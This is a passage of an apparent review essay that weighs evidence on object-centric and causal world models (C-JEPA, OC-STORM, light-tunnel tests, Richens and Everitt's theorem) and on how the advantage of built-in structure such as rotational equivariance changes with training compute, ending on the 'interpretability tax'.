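Do-JEPA beat the hidden-object version on these measures and on three others. But the control also beat the hidden-object version, and it made smaller errors than Do-JEPA in the first two columns. Most of the improvement therefore came from the additional simulations, not from the new training objective. In a single preliminary run, the hidden-object version also had a larger error in block position than the same design without hiding (40.4 pixels against 36.7), which agrees with the finding that hiding objects doesn't help in itself on Push-T.

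Better predictions of an action's effects did not produce better plans either. When Resani and Shi fine-tuned LeWM on paired simulations, Do-JEPA's objective reduced the error in predicted effects by 29.1% relative to a fine-tuned control. Yet planning success fell from 94% to 54% in a test of 50 attempts. It also fell to 58% for the control, so fine-tuning itself caused most of the drop. Adding a small module to a frozen LeWM avoided the drop but did not improve planning. The method also needs a simulator that can return to exactly the same state, which isn't possible with real robots.

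### Learning games from little experience

Researchers use games to test whether representing objects lets an agent learn from less experience. *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Jelley and colleagues, 2025) adds object representations to STORM, a world model in which an agent practises by playing imagined games. STORM learns partly by reconstructing the screen, so it can miss small but important details. A character covering 40 pixels of a 64 × 64 image makes up about 1% of the picture, so a model can omit it and still reconstruct nearly all of the image.

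In the new version, OC-STORM, a person outlines the important objects in typically 6 to 12 frames. Cutie, a pretrained segmentation model, then tracks those objects through the game and produces a vector for each. The world model receives these vectors along with the small image, so it combines structured and unstructured input.

Zhang and colleagues tested OC-STORM on 26 Atari games with a limit of 100,000 frames of experience. They scored each game so that random play gets 0% and a human player 100%. OC-STORM had a mean score of 134.8%, compared with 114.2% for STORM, but its median was only slightly higher, at 43.8% compared with 42.5%. OC-STORM did better on 18 games and worse on seven, and both models scored zero on the remaining game.

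Much of the difference between mean and median comes from one game, Krull, where STORM scored about 461% of the human level and OC-STORM about 760%. That gain accounts for more than half the increase in the mean. Objects also helped mainly where the segmentation model could find them. In the 13 games where it detected all the important ones, the mean rose from 147.7% to 186.2%, compared with 80.8% to 83.4% in the rest. The results also depended on which segmentation model was used. With SAM 2 in place of Cutie, OC-STORM's mean was 124.6% and its median fell to 35.0%, below STORM's. Zhang and colleagues chose the Cutie version because it scored best on these same games.

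The benefit was more consistent in Hollow Knight, a modern game with busy, animated backgrounds. With about three hours of play per boss fight, OC-STORM learned faster than STORM and got better results in most fights. This fits the explanation, because small characters are easiest to lose against such backgrounds.

"Sample efficiency" here counts only the frames of play, not the labelled data used to train Cutie or the work of a person deciding, for example, that Pong has three objects. Rodney Brooks has demanded that comparisons include such human work.

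AXIOM, from the AI company VERSES, builds in much more structure. It uses no neural network, so it falls outside the usual comparison between structured and unstructured networks. It represents a game with statistical mixture models, adds components to them as the game proves more complex, and updates them by Bayesian inference instead of gradient descent. *AXIOM* (2025) reports that the system learned simple games from pixels within 10,000 steps, more efficiently than deep reinforcement-learning systems with or without world models, and needed about a tenth as many parameters as standard models.

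The developers produced these results themselves on Gameworld 10k, a benchmark of simple games whose scenes suit a method that assumes objects. The results would be strong evidence against general networks only if they were independently replicated and also held in games with messier scenes. Both studies compared their methods with reinforcement-learning agents, not with pretrained general models such as GPT-6 Astra. A developer who already has such a model may care only about how much new experience it needs.

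### How far this is from large video models

The tasks in these experiments are tiny compared with those the largest world models are used for. Push-T has three objects on a plain background, and CLEVRER shows at most six at a time. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a different line of work, in which models are trained on video at large scale. Examples include OpenAI's Sora, DeepMind's Genie, NVIDIA's Cosmos and Meta's V-JEPA 2. Developers use these models to generate video, create interactive environments and plan for robots.

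Zidan and colleagues emphasise the large-scale pretraining of Genie, Cosmos and V-JEPA 2, and their survey treats object-centric representations as a separate category of world model. V-JEPA 2 apparently has no slots, since Nam and colleagues believe C-JEPA was the first model to combine a JEPA with an object-centric world model. It remains unclear whether Sora, Genie and Cosmos have any built-in object structure.

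Slots would also save less computation in scenes with more objects, because C-JEPA's speed advantage depends on having far fewer objects than patches. If a street scene needed 100 slots, attention would take 10,000 comparisons per frame, about a quarter of the 38,416 needed at DINO-WM's resolution. On Push-T, the fraction is about a thousandth.

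## Whether causal constraints pay off in practice

World models such as C-JEPA separate objects, but a model that does this may still not find the causal variables behind its inputs. Methods for causal representation learning try to find these variables by adding constraints based on interventions, different environments or the order of events. Their advocates claim that these constraints recover the true variables and that recovering them improves performance. The two claims need separate evidence, because a model can perform a task just as well with a mixture of the variables, and a causal assumption could improve predictions without recovering any variable.

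### A light tunnel with five known inputs

Researchers rarely know the true variables behind real images, so they mostly test whether methods recover them on simulated data that fit their own assumptions. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) instead uses a real apparatus, a small tunnel with a coloured light source at one end, a camera at the other, and two rotating polarising filters between them. A computer sets five inputs: the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ of the filters. Other sensors measure the light, the electric current and the angles.

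The physics is simple. The filters scale the light by a factor proportional to $\cos^2(\theta_1 - \theta_2)$ plus a small constant for leakage, and reflections from their frames reveal each filter's position. Different inputs therefore give different images, as most of the theory requires. An ordinary network trained with labels could recover all five inputs from the images.

Gamella and colleagues tested three methods that have to find the inputs without such labels:

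- **Contrastive CRL** received 10,000 images from each of six environments, five of which had an intervention on one input. The mean correlation between its outputs and the true inputs was 0.29, where 1 is perfect. On images from a noise-free simulator of the same tunnel, it was 0.89.
- **Multiview CRL** pairs each image with another measurement and should recover the inputs that affect both. It found the colours when the second measurement came from the light sensors. It failed to find a filter's angle in the image, even when the second measurement was almost a direct reading of that angle.
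- **CITRIS** received image sequences and a record of which input had changed at each step. The part of its representation assigned to an input explained on average only 9% of that input's variation on real images and 12% on simulated ones.

Contrastive CRL probably failed because of noise. Its theory and code assume that the same inputs always give the same image, but the tunnel's lights flicker and its camera adds errors. The other two methods did about as badly on the simulator, so noise can't be the main cause of their failures. Multiview CRL failed because of its image encoder, although the same architecture found the angles when trained with labels. Gamella and colleagues couldn't explain why CITRIS failed. They had reproduced the methods' original synthetic experiments and searched widely for good settings, but they don't rule out that another architecture or more data would help.

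The experiment tests only part of the problem. A computer chose the inputs, so the causal relations between them were artificial, and only the step from inputs to measurements was real. The experiment also covers only one apparatus and three methods. Still, a method meant for street scenes or medical images should be able to handle a system as simple as a coloured light and two filters.

No known study has replicated or improved on the results of this test. *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (2026) uses the same kind of light tunnel, but tests predictions from variables that the sensors already measure. In *CausalVerse*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025) instead built realistic simulations with 3 to about 100 known variables per scene. They too conclude that the methods remain hard to apply, particularly to complex images.

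### From the right variables to better results

Recovering the causal variables may not be enough for the task, because many theorems guarantee recovery of each variable only up to an unknown invertible function. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* that a variable transformed this way can't simply replace the true one when estimating the average effect of an action.

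Recovering a variable in the theorems' sense is enough for some questions but not for others. Suppose a tabletop's brightness is 0 on half of all days and 4 on the other half, an average of 2. An automatic system of lamps and blinds then holds it at 2.5 every day, which raises the average by 0.5. A model that outputs the square of the brightness has recovered the variable, because every brightness has a different square. But its average output falls from 8 to 6.25, so the system appears to darken the table. Such a transformation does no harm when the variable only needs to be held constant, as daylight does in a study of the lamp's effect.

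Causal assumptions can also help a model that makes no attempt to separate the hidden variables. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim propose a method for changed conditions that assumes the rule producing the label stays fixed, and trains for the worst plausible change in everything else. They tested it on Colored MNIST, a set of coloured digits designed around a single misleading cue, and reversed the link between colour and label in the test data. Their method scored 76%, while ordinary training and five established alternatives scored around 10%. On two collections of more realistic images, where the assumption holds approximately, they claim only competitive results.

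### When prediction favours the background

A defender of scale could argue that none of these constraints is necessary, because a network that predicts the world well enough must learn what causes what. Liu (2026), in *The Predictive-Causal Gap*, argues that it need not. He divides the world into a system $s$ that the user cares about and an environment $e$. Both follow linear rules with random bell-curve noise, and together they settle into stable long-run behaviour. An encoder turns them into a single number $y$, a weighted sum whose squared weights add to 1. Training minimises the error in predicting the next value of $y$ from the current one:

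$$R = \text{Var}(y_{t+1}) - \frac{\text{Cov}(y_t, y_{t+1})^2}{\text{Var}(y_t)}$$

Liu's theorem states that for some such worlds, every linear encoder with the lowest error gives more weight to the environment than to the system. For example, suppose the system $s$ and the environment $e$ are independent, each keeps half its value from one step to the next, and the new noise has variance 1 for $s$ and 0.1 for $e$. An encoder that stores $s$ has an error of 1, and one that stores $e$ has an error of 0.1. The encoder with the lowest error therefore stores only $e$, even if the user cares little about it.

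The example in Liu's own proof is less convincing because its best encoder lies 43.7° from the system axis, with a weight of 0.72 on the system and 0.69 on the environment, the reverse of the theorem's claim. The simpler case above does satisfy the theorem, so the claim still holds. The encoder in the proof also reveals a weakness in the loss. Its successive outputs have a correlation of only about 0.04, so it predicts almost nothing, and its error is low because its output hardly varies. Practical methods add a term to the loss to prevent this.

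Liu then trained small recurrent networks on a nonlinear oscillator driven by a drifting environment. When the networks had to predict both, the environment dominated their internal state in 55% of tasks (95% confidence interval 41–68%). When they had to predict only the oscillator, it did so in 24% (15–38%). After the environment's behaviour changed, the median prediction error rose by 82% for networks trained to predict both, but did not rise for those trained to predict only the oscillator.

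The results from these toy dynamics don't generalize far. In the theorem, the encoder has one output for two quantities and has to neglect one of them, whereas a large world model has hundreds of outputs. Liu's argument that capacity can't close the gap covers more flexible encoders, not encoders with more outputs. In the oscillator experiment, the environment helps cause the system's motion, so a good causal model should represent it. The "causal fidelity" score would penalize a model for doing so. Liu uses this score in his linear experiments, where it averaged 0.49, close to an even split between system and environment. The settings he lists for those experiments also give 2,450 combinations, not the 539 he reports, so the results need replication.

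A prediction loss still favors what is easy to predict, whether or not it matters for the task. The Atari world model had a related problem, because it could reconstruct nearly all of the screen while missing a small character. Specifying which quantities matter helps, and a reward or a task can do that without a causal graph.

### What robustness requires an agent to know

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent that makes near-optimal decisions under a sufficiently large set of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model. The result holds for any architecture and training method.

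The proof recovers the model from the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent bets on whether a tabletop will be bright or dark. Someone tells it that with probability $q$ they will switch on the lamp, and otherwise they will cover the table to make it dark. If a lit lamp makes the table bright with probability $r$, the chance of a bright table is $qr$, and the best bet changes when $qr = 0.5$. An agent that switches its bet at $q = 0.625$ must be acting as if $r = 0.8$. Repeating the test with the lamp switched off shows whether the lamp makes a difference. With enough such tests, Richens and Everitt can reconstruct every causal link that bears on the agent's reward, including links between variables it never observes.

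The theorem rests on demanding assumptions:

- The agent performs well under changes to every relevant variable in the environment, including random mixtures of changes.
- The agent knows which change has occurred.
- The best decision depends on the state of the environment.
- The agent's decisions don't affect the environment, which excludes most robotics.

The conclusion also holds only for "almost all" environments, because in a few finely balanced ones a causal link can't be detected from the agent's choices. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the reconstructed probabilities are slightly wrong and weak links may be missing. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to agents that affect their environment. *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, by Ceriscioli and Mohan, has since addressed that case.

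This doesn't contradict Liu's result, because his networks only had to predict one fixed world. It also doesn't mean that training at scale will produce a robust agent. As Richens and Everitt say, if the causal model can't be learned from the training data, no agent trained on that data will be robust in the required sense.

"Learned a causal model" also has a limited meaning here. The agent's decisions contain the same information as a causal model, but the proof doesn't show that its internal vectors represent each variable separately. Whoever runs the tests must also know which variables to change. Richens and Everitt tried their procedure on simulated agents in worlds with two hidden yes-or-no variables, whereas in a camera image nobody has named the variables.

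### What a JEPA recovers without built-in variables

The strongest theoretical result about the internal vectors of an unstructured model comes from *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026). LeJEPA trains an encoder to produce outputs that are similar for neighbouring moments and that follow independent bell curves of equal width over the whole dataset. LeWM, the compact world model from the planning experiments, extends this method to actions.

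Klindt and colleagues assume that the true variables $z$ also follow independent bell curves, and that each changes from one moment to the next by

$$z' = \rho z + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta$$

where $\eta$ is fresh noise and $\rho$ lies between 0 and 1. Any output of the encoder is then a sum of a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. From one moment to the next, these parts have correlations of $\rho$, $\rho^2$, $\rho^3$ and so on. With $\rho = 0.9$, the linear part keeps a correlation of 0.9, the quadratic part 0.81 and the cubic part 0.73. Since training rewards similarity between neighbouring moments, the best encoder is purely linear. The requirement of independent bell curves then leaves only rotations and reflections of the true variables.

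The remaining rotation is the ambiguity behind the earlier impossibility result, so one output can still mix the lamp's position with its brightness. This may not matter for planning, because rotation leaves distances unchanged, and a planner that looks for the shortest route to a goal finds the same route with or without the rotation. Reading the lamp's brightness requires labelled examples to find the right direction, but a linear probe is enough.

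Klindt and colleagues also prove that, within the class of worlds they consider, the guarantee holds only if the variables follow bell curves. They tested this on images of a simulated arm with two joints. When they drew the joint angles from bell curves, a linear map between the encoder's outputs and the true angles had an $R^2$ of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. When the images came from an agent pursuing goals, the overall score never exceeded 0.5, though at the best spacing between frames a linear probe predicted the two angles with scores of 0.80 and 0.78. Goal-directed behaviour covers a narrow range of positions and breaks several assumptions at once, so Klindt and colleagues recommend training data from something closer to random exploration.

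In another of their experiments, which bears on Liu's theorem, the encoder had fewer outputs than the world had variables. It kept roughly as many variables as it had outputs and lost the rest. Liu's encoder, with one output for two quantities, is an extreme case of this. A wider encoder would not have to keep one quantity at the expense of the other.

### Actions as interventions

Klindt and colleagues leave the effects of actions to future work. Liu, Huang and Shi (2026), in *I Act Therefore I Am*, take up that problem and show that actions can remove the remaining rotation. Their theorem recovers each causal variable separately, up to reordering and an invertible function of that variable alone. It requires the following:

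- The observations determine the state of the world completely and contain no noise.
- Each variable depends on the previous state, the recorded action and its own independent noise.
- For $d$ variables, there are at least $2d+1$ actions whose effects on those variables differ enough.
- Training finds the best possible encoder, one that predicts well and also preserves information about the state.

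An action serves the same purpose as a change of room in the earlier example of identifiability. If nudging the lamp makes its position less predictable but doesn't affect its brightness, outputs that mix the two become correlated after that action, so the model can rule them out. The number $2d+1$ comes from the two features of each variable's probability curve that the theorem uses, its slope and its curvature. The lamp's position and brightness therefore give four quantities, so the model needs four actions plus a baseline to compare them with, or five in all.

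The requirement that effects differ enough is stricter than it sounds. If the noise follows a bell curve, changing only the average outcome leaves the curvature the same, so some actions must also change how uncertain the outcome is. A robot whose pushes always carry the same random error would not meet the requirement, even if it pushed in many directions. In simulations, recovery got worse when actions changed only the average or only the uncertainty. Recovery also fell from 0.96 to 0.53, where 1 is perfect, as Liu and colleagues hid more of the observations.

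A-JEPA matched the true variables better than two unstructured models, LeWM and PLDM, in four simulated control tasks, including Push-T. In one task, PLDM's representation contained nearly all the information about the state but did not separate it cleanly into individual variables. A nonlinear decoder could reconstruct the state from it almost perfectly ($R^2$ of 0.989), but PLDM's individual outputs had an average correlation of only 0.485 with the individual variables.

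To test whether this helps under new conditions, Liu and colleagues trained the models on recordings of three kinds of robot and ran them on two others. A-JEPA's predictions still had an $R^2$ above 0.90 after 20 steps, while the other models' predictions deteriorated much more. This is the most direct evidence for the second claim, but it isn't conclusive. Each model predicted its own internal representation, so a model that leaves out hard-to-predict details can score well. No robot had to complete a task, and nobody knows the true variables in those recordings. Liu and colleagues also warn that something other than recovering the variables may have improved the predictions.

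A-JEPA also has built-in structure. It predicts each component separately, using only the earlier components it treats as causes. A general predictor that handles all components together could in principle do just as well with components that mix several variables. The actions supply the information needed to separate the variables, but A-JEPA's design makes separating them useful for prediction.

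### What a scaled agent would learn by acting

Even without causal constraints, a large agent that acts in many changing environments would probably learn much of the causal information its tasks require. Its actions are interventions, and it can't stay competent across varied changes if it is wrong about the effects that matter. It would learn less about variables that it never changes and that never affect its success. Skilled behaviour could make this worse, because an agent that always acts efficiently sees little of the variation needed to tell one cause from another.

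That information probably wouldn't be separated into one variable per output, because ordinary training doesn't penalise mixtures of variables that work equally well for prediction and planning. People could still recover it by describing interventions to the agent and inferring its causal beliefs from its choices, as in Richens and Everitt's proof. This method treats the network as a black box but needs a great many tests. People could also train a probe on labelled examples, as Klindt and colleagues did to read the arm's joint angles. But a probe can find only what the representation contains, and in the light tunnel Multiview CRL's image encoder failed to capture the filter angles. Both approaches require people to know in advance which variables to look for.

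Built-in constraints would therefore be most valuable for discovering variables that nobody has named, such as an unexpected cue that drives an agent's decisions. The light tunnel shows that methods for this are still unreliable, even with only five variables. A-JEPA's better recovery results come from simulations, so a noisy camera could make it unreliable too.

For language models, the case is more speculative, because they learn mainly from text written by others rather than from the results of their own actions. Richens and Everitt cite one encouraging example, a small GPT model trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers used a linear probe to find the state of the board in the model's internal vectors. When they altered that state, the model's predicted moves changed to match, even for boards unlike any in its training data. One limitation is that the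 researchers already knew to look for a board.

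## How the advantage of structure changes with compute

Sutton predicts that built-in knowledge loses its advantage as compute grows, so a structured model's win at one training budget is weak evidence against that prediction. A better test is how quickly each model's error falls as the budget rises, and whether it eventually stops falling.

For many networks, the loss (the average error on test data) roughly follows a power law in training compute $C$, which researchers count in floating-point operations, or FLOPs:

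$$L(C) = E + \frac{F}{C^{\gamma}}$$

The constant $F$ sets the height of the curve, and the exponent $\gamma$ sets how fast the loss falls. More compute cannot lower the loss below $E$.

Suppose that at some starting budget a structured model has half the loss of an unstructured one. The unstructured model has an exponent of 0.25 and no floor. The table shows what happens to the structured model's lead if it has the same exponent, a slightly smaller one, or the same exponent and a floor of 0.2:

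| Compute relative to the start | Unstructured | Structured, same exponent | Structured, exponent 0.20 | Structured, floor of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 16 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.287 | 0.350 |
| 256 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.165 | 0.275 |
| 4,096 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.095 | 0.238 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.031 | 0.209 |

If the exponents are equal, the structured model always has half the loss of the unstructured one, so the curves never meet. The absolute difference still shrinks from 0.5 to about 0.016 and may stop mattering to users.

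When the unstructured model's exponent is larger by 0.05, each $k$-fold increase in compute multiplies the ratio of the losses by $k^{-0.05}$. The ratio starts at 2, so the curves meet when

$$2\,k^{-0.05} = 1, \qquad k = 2^{1/0.05} = 2^{20} \approx 1{,}000{,}000$$

This result is very sensitive to the difference in exponents. A difference of 0.1 would bring the crossing forward to about a thousandfold increase in compute, and a difference of 0.02 would delay it to about a $10^{15}$-fold increase.

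In the last column, the structured model loses its lead after only a 150-fold increase in compute. A false assumption in the architecture could create such a floor, for example if a model has seven slots but its scenes contain twelve objects. At the starting budget, this model is indistinguishable from the other two.

### Measurements from rotational symmetry

Researchers have fitted curves like these to networks with a different kind of built-in structure, rotational symmetry. If someone rotates a molecule, the forces on its atoms rotate with it. A network $f$ that respects this for every rotation $g$ is called equivariant:

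$$f(g \cdot x) = g \cdot f(x)$$

An equivariant architecture guarantees this property, while an ordinary network has to learn it, often by training on randomly rotated copies of the examples (data augmentation).

*Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compared an ordinary transformer with an equivariant one on predicting how 3 to 10 rigid objects move as they fall and collide in a simulator. Training compute ranged from $10^{16}$ to $10^{19}$ FLOPs. At each level, the researchers trained models of several sizes, because training a small model for a long time can use as much compute as training a large one briefly.

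The best split differed between the two. With ten times the compute, the ordinary transformer should roughly double in size and train on five times as many examples, while the equivariant one should grow almost fivefold and train on about twice as many. Comparing them at a fixed size would therefore be unfair to one or the other. With the best split at each budget, the fitted losses were

$$L_{\text{ordinary}} = \frac{1.03}{C^{0.268}}, \qquad L_{\text{equivariant}} = \frac{0.14}{C^{0.236}}$$

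The equivariant transformer had about half the loss at every budget tested. Its fitted exponent is slightly smaller, so the two formulas would cross at around $10^{27}$ FLOPs, a hundred million times the largest budget tested. This estimate is unreliable because the 95% confidence intervals for the exponents (0.213–0.284 and 0.212–0.267) overlap almost completely. The true curves could be parallel or even move apart. With intervals this wide, an experiment covering a thousandfold range of compute could barely have detected the difference of 0.05 in the worked example.

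With compute fixed at $10^{18}$ FLOPs, the equivariant model's lead was much larger on small training sets. Data augmentation closed this gap when the ordinary transformer trained on the same examples thousands of times, but made no difference when it saw each example only once. A developer with little data could therefore rotate the examples instead of changing the architecture, but one with plenty of data and limited compute would still gain from the equivariant design.

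The ordinary transformer in this experiment also had objects built in. Both models received each object as a mesh of triangles. Half of their attention heads compared only triangles from the same object, and both models averaged their predictions over each object so that it moved as a rigid whole. Enforcing this rigidity improved results substantially in early tests. The experiment therefore can't show how a transformer without built-in objects would scale. The simulator supplied the object boundaries, which a slot model would have to find.

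### A gap that grows with scale

Chemistry offers larger datasets for such tests. An interatomic potential predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each one, replacing slow quantum-mechanical calculations. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained four kinds of network for this task on up to 34 million molecular structures. In all four, each atom repeatedly collects information from its neighbours. The last column below follows from the exponents:

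| Network | Treatment of rotation | Compute exponent | Extra compute needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain message-passing network | Nothing built in | 0.142 | 132 times |
| EGNN | Vectors that rotate with the molecule | 0.173 | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles, which rotation doesn't change | 0.255 | 15 times |
| eSEN | More detailed directional features that rotate with the molecule | 0.403 | 5.6 times |

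The gap between these curves widens as compute increases. If these trends continued, a thousandfold increase in compute would make eSEN's advantage over the plain network about six times as large, whereas Sutton's argument would suggest that the advantage should shrink. The gap also appeared on a more varied set of molecules, and it kept growing when the plain network trained on rotated copies of a small dataset.

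But symmetry alone can't explain the differences. EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN all respect rotational symmetry, yet their exponents range from 0.173 to 0.403. eSEN was already equivariant, but its exponent rose when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh gave it finer directional features. A network's ability to describe geometry seems to matter too.

They also tried to teach the plain network symmetry through the training loss, by penalising its errors on five rotated copies of each example. This took six times as much compute per example and left the compute exponent unchanged. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) instead applies an equivariance objective to a transformer's internal representation, and reports better scaling than with data augmentation. How much symmetry helps may therefore depend on how the training objective expresses it.

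The weakest part of Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's comparison is the unconstrained network. They also tried an ordinary transformer, but it soon stopped improving. In *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025) got one to work on molecules from the same database, OMol25. They first trained it to predict positions, forces and energies rounded into bins, much as a language model predicts words, and then fine-tuned it on the exact values. It had 1 billion parameters, and they call its accuracy competitive with that of a 6-million-parameter eSEN trained with the same number of FLOPs. The earlier failure was probably due to the training method, not a limit of transformers.

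Kreiman and colleagues also fitted scaling curves to transformers of up to 90 million parameters, which accurately predicted the performance of one with 306 million. But they compared the transformer with eSEN at only one budget. Their result shows that a general network can catch up at that budget, but it doesn't show which of the two would improve faster at larger budgets.

### A gap that shrinks with scale

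A third group found that built-in geometry became less useful as models and datasets grew. Qu, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *A recipe for scalable attention-based MLIPs*, trained an attention-based interatomic potential with and without two built-in encodings. One gives the network the angles between pairs of neighbouring atoms, and the other gives it distances between atoms. The table shows energy errors in thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) per atom and force errors in meV per ångström:

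| Parameters | Training structures | Energy error with / without encodings | Force error with / without encodings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 4 million | 1.46 / 1.75 | 9.35 / 10.21 |
| 85 million | 4 million | 1.16 / 1.25 | 6.88 / 7.55 |
| 35 million | 102 million | 0.85 / 0.98 | 6.61 / 7.22 |
| 85 million | 102 million | 0.67 / 0.64 | 5.10 / 5.23 |

Qu and colleagues conclude that the benefits of built-in geometry shrink or reverse with scale. Their energy results support this, but the trend for forces is less smooth. Removing the encodings raised the force error by 9–10% in each of the first three rows and by 2.5% in the last, so the decline depends on a single pair of models. The reversal in energy also depends on that pair, and the paper reports no margins of error for it. Two model sizes and two datasets are enough to suggest a reversal, but too few to establish how quickly the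 benefits change with scale.

Neither version has rotational symmetry built in, but the network learned it from data. When Qu and colleagues rotated test molecules, the directions of the predicted forces rotated almost perfectly with them (a cosine similarity of 0.9999, compared with 0.68 before training). *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* (2026) reports that another network without built-in rotational symmetry became more accurate and more nearly symmetric as it grew.

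Qu and colleagues kept other physical assumptions, such as conservation of energy and the rule that shifting a whole molecule changes nothing. They also kept a component that lets every atom exchange information with every other. It remained useful at the largest scale, where removing it raised the energy error of the 85-million-parameter model without encodings from 0.64 to 0.96. The component isn't specific to chemistry, so Sutton would have little reason to object to it.

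After both had trained on the full dataset, Qu and colleagues' model had a smaller energy error than a medium-sized eSEN (0.64 against 0.84) but a larger force error (5.24 against 4.76). This mixed result does not fit the claim that symmetry wins decisively at scale, or the claim that it is irrelevant there.

The best-known decision against built-in symmetry was made for AlphaFold 3, the 2024 version of Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structures of proteins and other biological molecules. According to Brehmer and colleagues, its developers found no benefit from an equivariant architecture and used an ordinary one with data augmentation. This shows that a leading scientific model can do without built-in rotational symmetry, but not how an equivariant version would have scaled, because a design choice for one system doesn't provide scaling exponents. The choice is consistent with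 Brehmer and colleagues' finding that augmentation can replace built-in symmetry when a model trains on the same examples many times.

### How hardware can erase a gain

All these exponents depend on what counts as compute. Developers pay for time on processors, and two networks that perform the same number of operations can take very different amounts of time. To compare a lower loss with a slower network, it helps to convert the loss into compute. If there is no floor and a structured model's loss is $r$ times its rival's, the rival needs

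$$\left(\frac{1}{r}\right)^{1/\gamma}$$

times as much compute to match it, where $\gamma$ is the rival's exponent. With an exponent of 0.1, a 10% lower loss is worth $(1/0.9)^{10}$, or about 2.9 times the compute. But if the structured model takes ten times as long to perform the same number of operations, the rival can do ten times as much training in the same period and will come out ahead.

Brehmer and colleagues' results come close to this situation. At the ordinary transformer's exponent of 0.268, halving the loss takes about 13 times the compute. Yet models with the same FLOP count differed by up to a factor of ten in training time, and the equivariant ones tended to use the processors less efficiently. If an equivariant model ran ten times slower, a 13-fold advantage in FLOPs would shrink to a 1.3-fold advantage in training time. Brehmer and colleagues counted FLOPs anyway because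 better software could remove much of the slowdown.

Kreiman and colleagues' transformer trained and ran faster than eSEN, although it had more than 150 times as many parameters. They explain that modern processors handle large, dense blocks of parallel arithmetic well, whereas the networks typically used in chemistry involve many sparse operations. Years of engineering for language models have also made transformer software very efficient. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, the 85-million-parameter model simulated molecules 3.6 times faster without the encodings. On the full dataset, the version with the encodings had a slightly smaller force error and a slightly larger energy error.

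A constant slowdown shifts a scaling curve sideways without changing its slope, so it delays a model with a better exponent from overtaking another but doesn't prevent it. With the exponents for eSEN and the plain network, if eSEN ran ten times slower, compute would have to grow about 35-fold to restore its relative advantage. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also measured training time directly, with every network on the same type of processor, and the advantage of the more structured networks still grew.

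Structured models can also be fast. *Platonic Transformers* (2025) builds symmetry into an ordinary transformer, though only for a limited set of rotations, such as those that leave a tetrahedron looking the same. On 4 million OMol25 structures, its force error was 9.33, compared with 12.64 for a small eSEN, and it processed data 2.6 times as fast. Slot Attention mostly uses the same operations as a transformer, so it may also avoid much of the hardware slowdown that equivariant networks have faced.

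### Why symmetry is a weak guide to objects

Slots differ from symmetry in a more basic way, because a physical symmetry can be exactly true. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (2026) summarises a common reply to Sutton, that in physics such properties are "not heuristics but truths about the world". Rotating an isolated molecule leaves its energy exactly the same, and more data won't reveal an exception. An architecture that allows only symmetric predictions therefore rules out no correct answer, so the symmetry itself can't create an error floor. Brehmer and colleagues deliberately chose a task with a known, exact symmetry, and even there they had to rotate the direction of gravity along with the scene.

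Object boundaries are usually approximate, and a decoder that draws each object separately can't exactly reproduce a lamp lighting a table. Such an error can go unnoticed in a small experiment. If a false assumption adds 0.01 to the loss, that is 2% of a loss of 0.5 but half of a loss of 0.02. A slot model could look as good as an equivariant network at small compute budgets and still level off at larger ones.

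A slot model also has to learn its grouping from data, and that grouping may improve as pretrained encoders improve. The exponent for a slot model would therefore depend on the encoder, the number of slots and the training images, so we can't infer it from the exponents for equivariant networks.

### What existing slot experiments suggest about the slope

Applying this reasoning to slots requires exponents for slot models and for comparable general networks. Some published experiments give rough hints, though they vary the amount of data instead of total training compute. Mamaghan and colleagues got 20–40% reductions in error from eight times as many images, with or without slots. If errors follow a power law with no floor, those reductions correspond to exponents between about 0.11 and 0.25. The similar improvements are consistent with parallel curves, but the range is too wide to rule out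 a difference of 0.05 between the exponents.

Didolkar and colleagues found that scores leveled off at about 16,000 training images. This looks like a limit on what more data can achieve, but at least part of it came from the frozen features rather than the slots, since fine-tuning the encoder improved the scores.

For causal structure, CausalRM was compared with a standard reward model at only one size, so we can't tell how the gap between them changes with compute. Training the standard model at CausalRM's other two sizes would give three points, which could reveal only a large change. Detecting a difference in scaling exponents as small as 0.05 would require many more runs, with settings tuned separately for each model at each compute budget.

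## What built-in interpretability costs and what it buys

The interpretability tax is the extra cost, or lost performance, that someone accepts in exchange for a model whose workings are easier to understand. It can mean two different quantities. Let $L_u(C)$ be the loss of an unstructured model trained with compute $C$, and $L_s(C)$ the loss of a structured one. At equal compute, the tax is the difference in loss, $L_s(C) - L_u(C)$. At equal performance, it is the multiplier $m$ that satisfies

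$$L_s(mC) = L_u(C)$$

If $m$ is 3, the structured model needs three times as much compute as the unstructured model to reach the target loss. If $m$ is below 1, it needs less. If the structured model's loss levels off above the target, no amount of extra compute will get it there.

A small gap in loss can correspond to a large gap in compute. Suppose the unstructured model's loss follows a power law with no floor and an exponent of 0.06. A structured model with a 1% higher loss then needs about 18% more compute to match it, so $m$ is about 1.18. With a 5% higher loss, $m$ is about 2.3. A structured model that needs 100 times the compute to match the unstructured model has a loss only 32% higher at equal compute.

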